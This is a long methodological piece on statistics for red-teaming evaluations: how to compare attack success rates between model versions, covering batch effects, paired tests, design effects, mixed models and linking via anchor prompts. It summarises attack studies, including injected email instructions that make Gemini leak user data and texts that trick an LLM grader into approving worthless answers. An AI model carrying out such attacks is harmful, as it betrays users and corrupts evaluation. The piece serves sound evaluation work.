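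Phang and colleagues saw signs of the same problem in tests that people had written to fool a particular model. In two rounds of one such test, the targeted model, RoBERTa-Large, scored well below chance. The models were much older and the tests were not about safety, but choosing prompts by one model's errors should have a similar effect in red teaming. The filtering also favored questions whose right answer human annotators had disagreed on. Similarly, a team that keeps only successful attacks will probably collect borderline requests and responses that the judge misclassified.

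Phang and colleagues recommend testing a range of models and not using the adversary model to measure how difficult the test is. This matters for the monthly team if it developed the new attacks by trying drafts on the old model and keeping the ones that worked, because the old model's 17% on those attacks would then be too high. If its rate on an unfiltered batch of the same difficulty would have been 14%, the new model's 18% is 4 points worse, not 1, and the team would have wrongly attributed the other 3 points to the attacks.

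### Replaying adaptive attacks

Adaptive attacks create this bias because the attacker fits them to one model. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish direct attacks, developed on the target itself, from transfer attacks, developed on a different model. Replaying an adaptive attack on a new model turns a direct attack into a transfer attack, so the two rates estimate different quantities.

Suppose two models are equally safe, and an adaptive attacker achieves 15% of its goals against each. If the team swaps the saved attacks, they succeed only 5% of the time on the model that they weren't made for. The new model will look 10 points safer on the old attacks and 10 points less safe on the new ones. This is a 20-point interaction, and it comes entirely from tailoring. (Replaying a conversation has a further problem, because the attacker's later messages respond to things that the new model never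 said.)

Google DeepMind's work on Gemini shows why replaying old attacks can mislead. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, planted instructions in emails and calendar entries to make the model send a user's private information to an attacker. In every scenario, at least one of their three adaptive methods found an attack that worked in over 70% of test conversations against a version of Gemini 2.0 with no defenses. Google then trained Gemini 2.5 to resist such attacks, using data that included variations on attacks that had worked before. Replaying the old attacks on Gemini 2.5 would therefore probably overstate its resistance to an attacker who was free to develop new attacks.

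For that reason, Shi and colleagues rerun their adaptive attacks against each version of Gemini. The monthly team can do the same by running one version of the generator separately against the old and new models, with the same instructions, starting examples, number of attempts, feedback and stopping rule. The prompts will differ, but both rates will measure direct attacks by the same attacker. These two searches are enough to measure the model effect. If the team also runs last month's generator against both models, it gets a full table of four rates, with generators in place of batches.

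### An example of equal effort

Gros and Gleave (2026), in *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs*, used this approach to compare ways of protecting a language model that grades other models' answers. An attacker tries to make the grader approve a worthless answer. Presenting the answer as the result of a tool call might prevent this, because OpenAI's published rules give tool results no authority to issue instructions. Gros and Gleave tested this prompt layout and four others on seven models and three grading tasks. A team could use the same design to compare two versions of a model instead of prompt layouts.

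Gros and Gleave ran 18 searches for each combination of model, task and layout, using three attacker models with six random seeds each. In each search, the attacker had seven turns to find a single text that would work on many questions. After each turn, it saw its text's success rate on 20 questions and some of the grader's responses. Gros and Gleave then measured the success rate of the best text from each search on 60 other questions, so that luck on the original 20 would not inflate the result.

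For GPT-5.4-mini on math grading, the attacks succeeded 71% of the time on average when the answer was in an ordinary user message and 97% when it was in a simulated tool result. Putting the answer in a tool result was meant to protect the grader, but it made the grader easier to fool. This comparison is much better evidence than replaying one layout's attacks on the other, because each layout was tested with attacks made for it.

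In a smaller experiment in the same study, Gros and Gleave reran the saved attacks on GPT-5.4-mini with its reasoning setting at medium. The success rate fell from 97% to 27% with the simulated tool result and from 71% to 25% with the ordinary message, so the gap between the layouts almost disappeared. Reasoning may have made the model much harder to fool, or the attacks may have been a poor fit for a model that reasons. As Gros and Gleave point out, nobody had tuned the attacks to the new setting, and only a fresh search for attacks could distinguish between these explanations.

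### What equal budgets leave unequal

Two searches with the same budget can get very different results by chance. In one layout, the 18 searches against GPT-5.4 on math grading had an average success rate of 43%, with a standard deviation of 42 points. A quarter of them found an attack that worked about 90% of the time or more, while others found almost nothing. A team that ran one search against each version of its model could easily see a large regression or improvement where there was none.

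When searches vary this much, the measured change also depends on which summary statistic the team uses. Moving GPT-5.4 from the ordinary message to the simulated tool result raised the average success rate by 32 points, but it raised the 75th percentile, which reflects the more successful searches, by 54 points. The average better represents a typical attacker, while a high percentile better represents one who can search many times and keep the best result. The team should choose the statistic that fits its threat model before it sees the results.

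An attacker may also be better suited to one target than the other. Gros and Gleave chose attackers that weren't among the models they tested, but they acknowledge that those attackers' biases are unclear. For the monthly team, the most likely bias favors the new model. If the team spent a year refining its generator against earlier versions, the generator's instructions and examples will suit those versions best. Giving the generator the same budget against the new model won't remove the new model's advantage. The team could check for this bias by adding an attacker that it didn't develop on either version.

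How much progress an attack makes with a given number of queries also depends on what the target reveals. Two of the attack methods that Shi and colleagues used rely on the probabilities that the target assigns to its possible responses, while another needs only the response itself. If a new model no longer reveals those probabilities, methods that need them will lose their guidance, even with the same number of queries. The new model would then be harder to attack in practice, but for a reason that has little to do with how it was trained to respond.

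A search may also have stopped improving against one model while it is still improving against the other. Shi and colleagues report how many queries each method needed to find its best attack, and that attack's success rate. The monthly team could also plot the success rate against the number of queries for both models. If the new model is safer than the old one after 20 queries but less safe after 200, which model is safer depends on how many queries the attacker in the threat model would make.

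A fair comparison between two models doesn't show how well either would withstand the strongest possible attack. Gros and Gleave limit their conclusions to which layouts were easier to attack with their budget. They note that more skilled attackers might find a different pattern, or might succeed so often against every layout that no difference remained.

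## How large must a difference be before it is more than chance?

Even a fair comparison between two models can show a difference that is only luck. Suppose the monthly team ran 500 attack prompts against each month's model, every prompt with its own goal, and 60 succeeded last month (12%) and 90 this month (18%). The standard error of the difference is roughly how far the result would typically move if the team repeated the exercise with new prompts. For two rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, each from *n* independent attacks, it is

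SE = √[(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / *n*].

Here the standard error is 2.25 percentage points, so the 6-point rise is about 2.7 standard errors. This ratio is called *z*. By convention, a difference is significant if *z* is above 1.96 or below −1.96, because chance would produce a *z* that far from zero less than 5% of the time if the true rates were equal. It would produce a *z* at least as far from zero as 2.7 less than 1% of the time.

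Much safety research omits even this step. Machado, Macedo and colleagues (2025) looked at 40 papers on language model safety for *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations* and found that only 10% used statistical methods to analyze the attack success rate further.

A confidence interval for the difference between two rates is a better test than checking whether the rates' separate intervals overlap, because those can overlap even when the difference is significant. In this example, the 95% confidence intervals are 9.4% to 15.1% for the old model and 14.9% to 21.6% for the new one, which overlap slightly. The interval for the difference is 1.6 to 10.4 points, which excludes zero. The evalstats software, described in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), emphasizes intervals on differences for this reason.

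### When whole batches differ

The calculation so far treats the 500 prompts as independent draws from everything the generator might write. But one run of the generator may produce a batch that is harder as a whole, for example because the attacker model settled on an unusually effective style. Suppose that batches from the same generator, with the same settings, differ by a standard deviation of 4 points beyond sampling noise. Each month has its own batch, so this variation enters twice:

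SE = √(2.25² + 4² + 4²) = 6.1 points.

Now *z* is only about 1.0. Chance would produce a gap this large about a third of the time.

Writing more prompts in each batch hardly helps. With 50,000 prompts a month, the sampling noise would almost disappear, but the standard error would still be 5.7 points. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) similarly argues that if judges differ in which systems they favor, only adding judges, not test questions, reduces the resulting uncertainty.

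More batches do help. If the team runs several batches of 500 against each model, it can average them, and the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of batches. The team must also estimate the variation between batches from a handful of results, so it should use the *t* distribution, which demands a larger ratio than 1.96 when there are few batches. If the rates and the variation turn out as assumed, the results are:

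| Batches per model | Standard error | *t* | *t* needed for significance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.7 points | 2.20 | 2.31 |
| 6 | 2.5 points | 2.41 | 2.23 |

The team may not need more prompts. Generating the original 500 prompts per model in five batches of 100 would lower the standard error from 6.1 to 3.4 points, and 20 batches of 25 would lower it to 2.6. Each batch has to come from a separate run of the generator, because pieces cut from a single batch would all have the same style.

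*Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026) applies this principle to a trained defense. It calculates the average attack success rate for each of four training runs, then builds a *t* interval from those four averages instead of from the thousands of individual results.

### How large the batch effect is

The 4 points are an assumption, and published repeats do not settle the real figure. The success rates in the three identical runs of *AMT-X* have a standard deviation of 6.3 points, but each run had only 42 attacks, and sampling noise alone could produce a standard deviation of up to about 7 points. The repeated runs in *Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* also varied no more than expected with so few tasks. Three runs are far too few to rule out a batch effect in either case. An observed standard deviation of 6.3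 points across three runs is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 3 to 40.

*Large Empirical Case Study* (2026) provides clearer evidence from a red-teaming program that records the situations it has reached and returns to them to explore further. With one setting, runs with five random seeds averaged 4.6 findings each, with a standard deviation of 6.0. If findings turned up independently at a steady rate, the standard deviation would be about √4.6, or 2.1. With another setting, the average was 1.8 and the standard deviation 1.3, which is what the same assumption predicts. So the seed can have a large effect or none, depending on how the program is set up.

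Results on ordinary benchmarks can also vary more than simple sampling predicts. Buran and Čadek report in *Benchmarks as Random Variables* that this often happens when evaluations are repeated, especially for AI agents.

A team can measure the batch effect for its own generator by running several batches against one unchanged model. If the success rates of batches of 500 have a standard deviation of 4.3 points, and sampling noise accounts for 1.5, the batch effect is √(4.3² − 1.5²), or about 4 points. The team can refine this estimate with data from every month in which the generator stays the same.

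### Giving both models the same batch

The team can avoid much of the batch effect by running both models on the same prompts, since a hard batch is then hard for both. Suppose the 500 shared prompts have these results:

| | Succeeds on new model | Fails on new model |
|---|---|---|
| **Succeeds on old model** | 40 | 20 |
| **Fails on old model** | 50 | 390 |

The rates are still 12% and 18%. McNemar's test ignores the 430 prompts on which the models had the same result, and asks whether the other 70 split more unevenly than coin tosses would:

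*z* = (50 − 20) / √(50 + 20) = 3.6.

If the models were equally vulnerable, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 2,300 tries. The standard error of the difference also falls from 2.25 to 1.65 points.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals*, by Miller (2024) of Anthropic, shows that pairing lowers the variance of the estimated difference between two models by twice the covariance of their scores, divided by the number of prompts. The more the same prompts tend to be hard for both models, the more precise the comparison becomes. This reduction in variance requires no extra data.

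Researchers often fail to use a paired test when they score the same requests twice. Machado and colleagues gave each of seven models the same 520 harmful requests with different additions to the prompt, and compared the scores with a Mann-Whitney test, which treats the two sets of scores as unrelated. A paired test would probably have detected smaller effects.

Pairing also reduces the number of prompts a team needs. Miller's planning formula, for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ at the usual 5% significance level, is

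*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (variance of the difference on each prompt) / δ².

By this calculation, detecting the 6-point rise takes about 300 shared prompts, compared with about 550 prompts per model if each model gets different prompts. Detecting a 2-point rise would take about 2,700 shared prompts if the models' results still differed on the same proportion of prompts.

The *z* of 3.6 supports the claim that the new model is weaker against attacks like the ones in this batch. The next batch might not suit the new model's weaknesses as well, so the team still needs several batches to make a claim about future ones, but fewer than when each model had separate batches. Suppose the gap between the models varies from batch to batch with a standard deviation of 2 points. Three shared batches give a *t* of 4.0, just short of the 4.30 needed, and four give 4.6, well above the 3.18 needed. With separate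 batches, the team needed six for each model, or 12 in all.

Gros and Gleave, whose attack searches varied enormously, included this kind of luck in their intervals with a nested bootstrap, which simulates reruns of a study by drawing repeatedly from its own results. In each of 10,000 simulated reruns, they drew a new set of searches for each attacker model and a new set of test questions, using the same questions for both conditions. The intervals therefore reflect luck in the searches and the questions, but not in the choice of attacker models, because every rerun used the same three.

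Running each prompt several times reduces only the noise from the target's own randomness. In one of Miller's examples, the model's chance of answering correctly varies evenly from 0 to 100% across questions. Asking each question twice cuts the variance by a third and asking it four times cuts it by half, but repetition can never remove more than two-thirds. Miller also advises against lowering the temperature to get steadier scores, because the model would then tend to get each question always right or always wrong. In the same example, this triples the variance that repetition can't remove.

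### Several prompts for each goal

Many generators write several prompts for each goal, and those prompts tend to succeed or fail together. Survey statisticians use the design effect to describe how much information this costs. If each goal has *m* prompts, and the correlation between the results of two prompts for the same goal is ρ, then

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ.

With 100 goals, five prompts for each and a correlation of 0.4, the design effect is 2.6, so the 500 prompts give about as much information as 192 independent ones. The standard error in the original comparison rises from 2.25 to 3.6 points and *z* falls to about 1.7, even without a batch effect. Writing 50 prompts for each goal would raise that 192 only to 243, and more prompts could never raise it above 250, so the team would learn more by adding goals.

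This applies when the team selects goals separately each month. If it uses the same 100 goals in both months, it should instead calculate the change for each goal and base the standard error on those 100 changes. If it counts goals achieved, it has 100 yes-or-no results per model, no matter how many prompts it wrote.

Ignoring the grouping can make a result seem far more precise than it is. Miller calculated standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks with groups of related questions. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text, the standard error that accounted for the grouping was 3.05 times the one that ignored it. On RACE-H, which has fewer questions per passage, it was only 1.10 times as large. In red teaming, Monteuuis and colleagues calculate their intervals as if 1,000 prompts with five attack seeds each gave 5,000 independent results. If the correlation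 between seeds were 0.4, those results would give about as much precision as 1,900 independent ones.

In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) tested how well the design effect works in practice, using math problems with many variants per template. Scores on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when every problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when they came from only ten templates. The usual 95% intervals were about equally wide in both cases, but they contained the true score 99% of the time with 100 templates and only 51% of the time with ten.

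Resampling whole templates, a common remedy, raised the figure for ten templates to only 85%, because ten are too few to show how much templates vary. Qiu got close to 95% by estimating the correlation from other problems in advance and widening the intervals to match. The monthly team could similarly estimate its correlation from earlier months.

That correction worked less well for the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts. Intervals for ten templates contained the true value only 76% of the time, so a team that counts any success within a set number of attempts should use the correction cautiously. The correlation also varies widely between tests. It was about 0.74 for the math templates but only about 0.04 for software tasks from the same code repository.

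### One model for all the sources of variation

A mixed-effects logistic model can handle goals, batches and target models together. It predicts the log-odds of success for each attack:

logit P(success) = β₀ + β₁ × new + *u*(goal) + *v*(batch) + *w*(model, batch).

- β₀ is the baseline, the log-odds that an average attack succeeds on the old model.
- β₁ is the difference between the models. The variable "new" is 1 for the new model and 0 for the old one. A β₁ of 0.48 multiplies the odds of success by about 1.6, which is enough to take a rate from 12% to 18%.
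- *u*(goal) is how much easier or harder a goal is than average. This term accounts for prompts that share a goal.
- *v*(batch) is how much a batch raises or lowers the success rate against both models.
- *w*(model, batch) is any further weakness or strength of one model against one batch. If this term varies a lot, the gap between the models depends heavily on which batch the team happened to generate.

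The last three terms are random effects, so the analysis treats the goals and batches as samples from a larger population and estimates how much that population varies. This allows conclusions about future batches. Mobility Engineering Tech's *The Purpose of Mixed-Effects Models in Test and Evaluation* describes the same technique in defense testing, where a system performs differently from day to day and the military wants to know how it will perform on other days.

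If each month's model faced only its own single batch of prompts, no analysis could separate the difference between models (β₁) from the differences between batches, so the team needs to run both models on several batches. If both models receive exactly the same prompts, the team should also add a term for each prompt to the statistical model. β₁ describes the change for a given goal and batch, and the same β₁ produces a smaller change in the overall success rate when goals differ greatly. The team should therefore convert the results back into predicted success rates before reporting them.

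The NIST report that distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy recommends models of this kind. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, applied them to 22 language models on three benchmarks. Their estimates of generalized accuracy were similar to those from simple averages and had narrower intervals, but relied on more assumptions.

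These models also show where the variation comes from. In a NIST example, the tested models averaged about 83% on each of two reasoning tasks. On questions about tables of penguins, they answered each question fairly consistently, but some questions were much harder than others. On questions about logical fallacies, difficulty varied less but the answers were less consistent. Repeated runs would therefore help more on the fallacy task, and additional questions would help more on the penguin task. A red team could use the same breakdown to decide whether to add attempts, goals or batches.

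The UK AI Security Institute has built software for a Bayesian version, which combines the data with a stated prior assumption about plausible values. In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) tested it on 11,650 results from GAIA, a benchmark of tasks for AI agents. On most tasks, a model passed either every attempt or none, a pattern that an ordinary logistic model handles poorly. They recommend a beta-binomial model, which gives each task its own success rate. Red-teaming data may need the same treatment, since the attack goals for Claude Opus 4.5 were unevenly difficult.

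*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, which also uses the HiBayES software, found that ignoring the grouping could make models appear to differ when they do not. Its Bayesian estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than estimates from resampling whole groups. A prior is particularly useful with only three or four batches, because standard software may then estimate the batch effect as zero and report a much too narrow interval.

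One piece of advice in *HiBayES* is unsafe for this purpose. Luettgau and colleagues say that two models perform equivalently if one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's. But an interval can be wide simply because the team collected little data. If the old model failed on 12 of 100 prompts and the new one on 300 of 2,000, the intervals would be roughly 7% to 20% and 13% to 17%. By that rule the models are equivalent, yet the old model's true rate could easily be half the new one's. (Showing that a new model is no worse than its predecessor takes a different kind of test, with a margin chosen in advance.)

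### When almost nothing succeeds

The usual formula breaks down for very safe models. If no attack succeeds, the estimated standard error is zero, as if the team knew for certain that the model could never fail. This situation is common. Downey-Webb, Jogunola and Ajao (2025), in *Safeguarding Efficacy in Large Language Models*, report a 0% success rate for one attack method against Llama 2, with 200 prompts per method. Better methods show how much that result leaves open:

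| Method | 95% interval for 0 successes in 200 |
|---|---|
| Usual formula | 0% to 0% |
| Wilson | 0% to 1.9% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0% to 1.8% |
| Bayesian, all rates equally likely beforehand | 0.01% to 1.8% |

The Wilson interval contains every true rate within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, where the standard error is calculated from that true rate. The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities and tends to be wider than necessary. The Bayesian interval comes from a Beta(1 + *s*, 1 + *n* − *s*) distribution, where *s* of the *n* attacks succeeded.

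*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) compared these methods on simulated evaluations with known true rates. The CLT, or central limit theorem, justifies the usual formula for large samples. With 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and they did worse with fewer questions. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals performed well at every size. For questions in related groups, only a Bayesian model that included the grouping was reliable throughout.

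Miller recommends the usual formula for evaluations with many questions, and Bowyer and colleagues accept it for those with thousands. For attack success rates, the number of successes also matters. A sample of 5,000 attacks is large by most standards, but if only three succeed, the usual interval extends below zero.

When success counts are near zero, the result also depends on the statistical method. If successes rise from 0 to 5 in 200 attacks, Fisher's exact test, which is designed for small counts, gives a p-value of 0.06, which is not significant at the usual 5% level. The Bayesian calculation gives a 98.5% probability that the new model's true rate is higher. Bowyer and colleagues found Fisher's test overly cautious for small samples and prefer the Bayesian approach. That preference makes sense for a safety test, where missing a regression may do more harm than a false alarm.

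None of the intervals in the table accounts for attacks being grouped by goal. If the 200 failed attacks covered only 40 goals, a cautious team would treat them as 0 successes in 40, and the Wilson interval would extend to 8.8%. Some samples are too small for any of these methods to be very useful, and evalstats does not report statistics for fewer than 15 results.

### Testing many kinds of harm at once

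A team that tests each category of harm separately will get false alarms. If nothing has changed and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one of six categories shows a significant difference at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95⁶, or 26%. With 16 categories, it is 56%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests to keep the chance of any false alarm below 5%. Downey-Webb and colleagues used it for comparisons among six harm categories. It is simple but can miss real regressions. The Benjamini-Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the categories it flags. The team sorts its *m* probabilities (p-values) from smallest to largest, finds the last one no larger than its rank times 5% divided by *m*, and flags that category and all before it. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) uses this method to find test questions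 whose difficulty changes with translation.

Suppose six categories have p-values of 0.004, 0.011, 0.020, 0.040, 0.30 and 0.60. Bonferroni requires a value below 0.0083 and flags only the first. Benjamini-Hochberg flags the first three, because 0.020 is below 3 × 0.05 / 6, or 0.025. If a flag leads only to a closer look, Benjamini-Hochberg is probably better.

Splitting the results also leaves few prompts in each category. Downey-Webb and colleagues single out GPT-4's 21.42% success rate on prompts about malicious use as a critical concern, compared with 10.71% for the much smaller Phi-2. Those percentages match 6 and 3 successes out of 28. The Wilson intervals would be about 10% to 40% and 4% to 27%, so we can't tell from these data which model was weaker.

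Luettgau and colleagues argue that a hierarchical model makes corrections for multiple tests unnecessary because it estimates all the categories together. It pulls each category's estimate towards the overall average, most strongly where data is scarce, which prevents many false alarms. But if the new model has become weaker in only one small category, this will also make that regression look smaller. The team should therefore look at the raw counts as well.

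All the categories in one month may also share a batch effect. If most of them rise together, a harder batch could explain the whole rise, and corrections for multiple tests won't remove that effect. The old model's results on the same batch would show whether the batch explains the whole rise. If only one category rises, the team can generate several new batches for that category alone and run both models on them.

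## Can results from different attack sets be put on one scale?

Running the old model on the new attacks is the most direct way to separate a change in the model from a change in the attacks, but a team can't always do it. The old model may no longer be available, and after two years of monthly tests there would be two dozen old versions to run on every new batch.

Examination boards face the same difficulty. Each year new students answer new questions, so a higher average could mean better students or an easier exam. Specialists in educational testing link the two exams through shared questions or shared students. In common-item linking, both exams include some of the same questions, called anchor items, and the scores on them show how the two groups of students differ. In common-person linking, one group takes both exams, and its scores show how the exams differ.

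A red team can keep attack prompts or goals from one batch to the next as anchor items, or it can run unchanged reference models on every batch as common test-takers.

### Attack strength minus model resistance

The simplest statistical basis for linking is a model that the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960. *Messier* (2026), which combines results from many tests of AI agents, uses it in its usual form, where an agent's chance of completing a task depends only on the agent's ability minus the task's difficulty. For attacks, it becomes

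log-odds of success = attack strength − model resistance,

where the log-odds of a probability *p* are ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

In the monthly example, the attack success rate rose from 12% to 18%. If we treat each batch as a single attack of average strength, the log-odds rose from −1.99 to −1.52, so

0.48 = increase in attack strength − increase in model resistance.

This is one equation with two unknowns, so the 0.48 difference could come entirely from stronger attacks or entirely from a less resistant model. The attacks could also be 1.48 points stronger and the model 1 point more resistant.

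Using some of the same prompts in both months supplies the missing equation. Suppose the team kept 200 prompts from last month, and they succeeded 12% of the time against the old model and 13% against the new one. The strength of those prompts hasn't changed, so the model's resistance must have fallen by about 0.1. The new attacks are therefore about 0.4 stronger than the old ones.

### An example with reference models

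Suppose instead that the team has no anchor items but ran several reference models on both batches:

| | Last month | This month | Shift in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference models (average) | 10% | 16% | 0.54 |
| Target model | 12% | 18% | 0.48 |

The reference models have not changed, so their shift measures how much stronger the attacks became. If the target were as resistant as last month's, the same shift of 0.54 would have taken it from 12% to about 19%. It scored 18%, so it has not worsened relative to the reference models.

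Both rates rose by 6 percentage points here, but comparing changes in percentage points is unreliable when the reference models are much safer than the target. If the reference models' rate had risen from 2% to 4%, the shift in log-odds would be 0.71, and we would expect an unchanged target's rate to rise from 12% to about 22%. Treating a varied batch as one average attack also introduces some error. Both problems are smaller when the reference models' rates are close to the target's.

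The estimate is also uncertain. With 500 prompts a month, one reference model and independent results, the 95% interval for the target's shift relative to the reference model would run from −0.58 to 0.45. At the upper end, the new model's odds of failing would be about 1.6 times the old model's, as large as the apparent regression first seen on the dashboard. The interval should be narrower in practice because the models share their prompts, and adding reference models would narrow it further.

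### Attacks that don't gain equally against every model

The calculation assumes that the new attacks' effectiveness increased by the same amount against all models, but this increase is measured only on the reference models.

If the team improved its generator by trying drafts on the reference models, the new attacks may work better on those models than on the target. An unchanged target might then have shifted by only 0.20, from 12% to 14%. The target's actual score of 18% would be a regression of 4 points, but the comparison with the reference models would hide it. The opposite mistake is possible if the new attacks exploit a tool that the target has and the reference models lack. An unchanged target would then shift by more than 0.54 and appear to have become less safe.

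Unequal gains are common, as the regenerated prompts of AIR-BENCH Live showed. One cause is that models differ in capability. Maple and colleagues explain that some attacks work only on models that can decode or follow a disguised request, and that a weaker model may respond harmlessly because it doesn't understand. If a generator starts writing such attacks, small reference models could show no increase in attack strength.

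*Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) links how well attacks transfer between models to how similarly the models represent text internally. The best reference models would then be those similar to the target, especially earlier versions of it.

The team can partly check the assumption by looking at each reference model separately. If three of them shifted by 0.50, 0.54 and 0.58, equal gains are plausible. Shifts of −0.10, 0.52 and 1.20 have the same average, but an unchanged target could have shifted by almost any amount in that range, so the team could conclude very little from the target's 0.48.

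### Linking in AI benchmarks

Most experience with linking AI tests comes from measuring capability. In *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) used results from more than 3,000 models to estimate how difficult each question in five benchmarks is, how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones, and how often weak models get it right anyway. Fitting all the questions at once would have taken too much computing power, so they split the questions into subsets of at least 100 and fitted each subset separately, which left each with its own scale. Because every model had answered every question, they could use the models' results as the common reference, a method called common-person linking. They aligned the scales by matching the means and standard deviations of those results.

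The linked scale made much shorter tests possible. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, an adaptive test with 41 questions gave ability estimates close to those from all 5,600. But a monthly red team may have only five reference models rather than thousands. With so few, the standard deviation could easily be off by a third by chance, so it is safer to estimate only a shift in attack strength, without also rescaling the scores.

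*Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (Federiakin, 2025) recommends that leaderboards instead use common items, which are questions repeated from one version to the next. When the questions change, the same score can represent different levels of ability, so psychometricians require the estimated difficulty of the common items to be the same in both versions. The second version of the Hugging Face leaderboard, which ranks openly available language models, replaced all six tests with harder ones. It kept no common items, so the general-ability estimates from the two versions cannot be compared.

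Federiakin suggests linking the versions through tasks from the Big Bench benchmark. But Federiakin's lists of tests include Big Bench tasks only in the second version, so someone would have to run them on models from the first. It would be easier to link the versions through models already tested on both.

Overlaps can also link many tests in a chain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), from the research group Epoch AI, combines results from many tests into one scale, which allows comparison of models tested years apart on different benchmarks. *Messier* ranked 74 models on its own collection of tasks and found a rank correlation of 0.84 with Epoch's index, but agreement across such a varied group is again weaker evidence about two versions of one product.

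*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) treats each version of a benchmark as a separate test on a common scale. It assumes a new version has started when, between two consecutive dates, more than half of the models scored on both dates change score and the median change is at least one percentage point. A red team could use a similar rule to detect changes in its own test. If the scores of unchanged reference models all shift together on unchanged prompts, something else in the test has changed, perhaps the judge.

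Linking can work even when every target gets different prompts. In *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026), a generator makes plain requests harder by combining them with features such as roleplay, and a panel of reference models places the resulting prompts on a Rasch scale. The method looks for prompts that a given target passes about half the time. Every target's raw pass rate is therefore near 50%, and targets are compared by how difficult their prompts had to be. These prompts are also efficient, because the information from one trial in the Rasch model is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*). A prompt with a 50% chance of success gives about 13 times as much information as one with a 2% chance.

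Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter proposes a similar bank of red-teaming attacks whose strength a panel of models has already measured. Generated prompts can all be easier or harder than human-written ones by a constant amount, so the chapter recommends comparing 20 to 50 matched pairs and correcting for the constant if the difficulties have a correlation above 0.8. This may be adequate for a rough comparison of models, but it isn't precise enough for the monthly team. With 25 pairs, a correlation of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 1.5 in difficulty, the estimated constant could be off by almost 0.4 in either direction, and the whole change in the monthly example is only 0.48.

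### Garak's "bag" of models

Garak, the open-source scanner, uses reference models to help users interpret their results. According to Garak's *Calibration* page, its developers assemble a "bag" of recent models in a range of sizes, mostly with open weights and with no more than two from the same provider. They run each attack test on the whole bag and calculate the mean and standard deviation of the pass rates, where the pass rate is 100% minus the attack success rate. A user's model then gets a Z-score:

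*Z* = (target's pass rate − bag's mean pass rate) / bag's standard deviation.

Suppose the bag's mean is 90%, its standard deviation is 4 points, and the target's pass rate is 88%. The target's Z-score is −0.5, somewhat worse than average. If stronger attacks lower every model's pass rate by 6 points, the Z-score correctly stays at −0.5. This works only if the team reruns the bag on the new attacks. If the team instead compares the target's new pass rate of 82% with the stored mean of 90%, the Z-score drops to −2.0, which looks like a severe regression.

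The Z-score also depends on which models are in the bag. If Garak's developers replace older models with safer ones and the mean rises to 94%, a target that still passes 88% of the time falls from −0.5 to −1.5. They acknowledge that old models are a poor reference, but that updating the bag often makes runs hard to compare.

Garak also combines its results into an overall score from 1 to 5. According to Garak's *Tier-Based Score Aggregation* page, this score is deliberately not stable over time, and a newer version of the scanner will most likely give the same target a worse score. Scores are comparable only if they come from the same version and configuration. Garak prints a checksum with each score, and scores with different checksums are not comparable. Garak's developers also rule out comparing scores from different attack tests, because the raw scores have no common scale.

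### Anchors and reference models that stop working

An anchor item is a fixed prompt, so it can leak into training data. A leaked anchor is worse than an ordinary leaked prompt because it also distorts the results for the new attacks. Suppose the new model has learned to refuse the anchors and its attack success rate on them falls from 12% to 6%, while its rate on the new attacks is 18%. The link would show the model as 0.76 logits more resistant and the attacks as 1.24 logits stronger. The team would believe the model was safer even if it had become weaker against everything except the anchors.

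It helps to keep anchors private and to avoid using them to choose between candidate models. The team can also add a few anchors every month and retire the oldest. If old and new anchors succeed equally often against reference models, but the old ones succeed much less often against the target, the old ones have probably leaked.

Psychometricians have formal checks for differential item functioning, which occurs when a question is unexpectedly easy for one group of test-takers given the group's overall ability. But *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), a statistical audit of a safety benchmark, treats applying these checks to small groups of language models that are not independent of each other as an unsolved problem. A person should therefore review any anchor that a check flags before the team removes it.

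The meaning of an anchor can change even if its wording doesn't. Instructions for exploiting a software flaw become much less dangerous once everyone has installed the fix. A request to find someone's home address tests something different once the model can search the web. If the team changes its content policy, a response that used to count as a successful attack may no longer count as one. The team should review its anchors whenever the model's tools or the policy change.

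Reference models can become unavailable. Maple and colleagues selected ten models for their benchmark but lost two because the company hosting them changed its service shortly afterwards. Keeping a copy of an open-weight model avoids this. If the team has to replace a reference model, it should first run the old and new models on the same batch so that later results can be put on the same scale as earlier ones.

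A reference model can also become too weak to be useful. If its attack success rate rises from 96% one month to 98% the next, with 500 prompts each month, the log-odds rise by 0.71, but the 95% margin of error is about 0.8 because the model resisted so few attacks in either month.

### More than one kind of safety

A single scale makes sense only if resistance is roughly a single trait. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* reports evidence that it is not. If one trait explained the results, the correlations between test items would show one strong pattern and noise, but its audit found several patterns too strong to be noise. A statistical model with three related traits, for standard, contextual and copyright requests, also consistently predicted unseen results better than the best one-trait model.

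If the team's anchors are all standard harmful requests and the new batch is mostly copyright requests, the anchors may be a poor guide to how the model's resistance has changed. The team should link each broad type of attack separately, with its own anchors, even though this leaves fewer prompts for each link.

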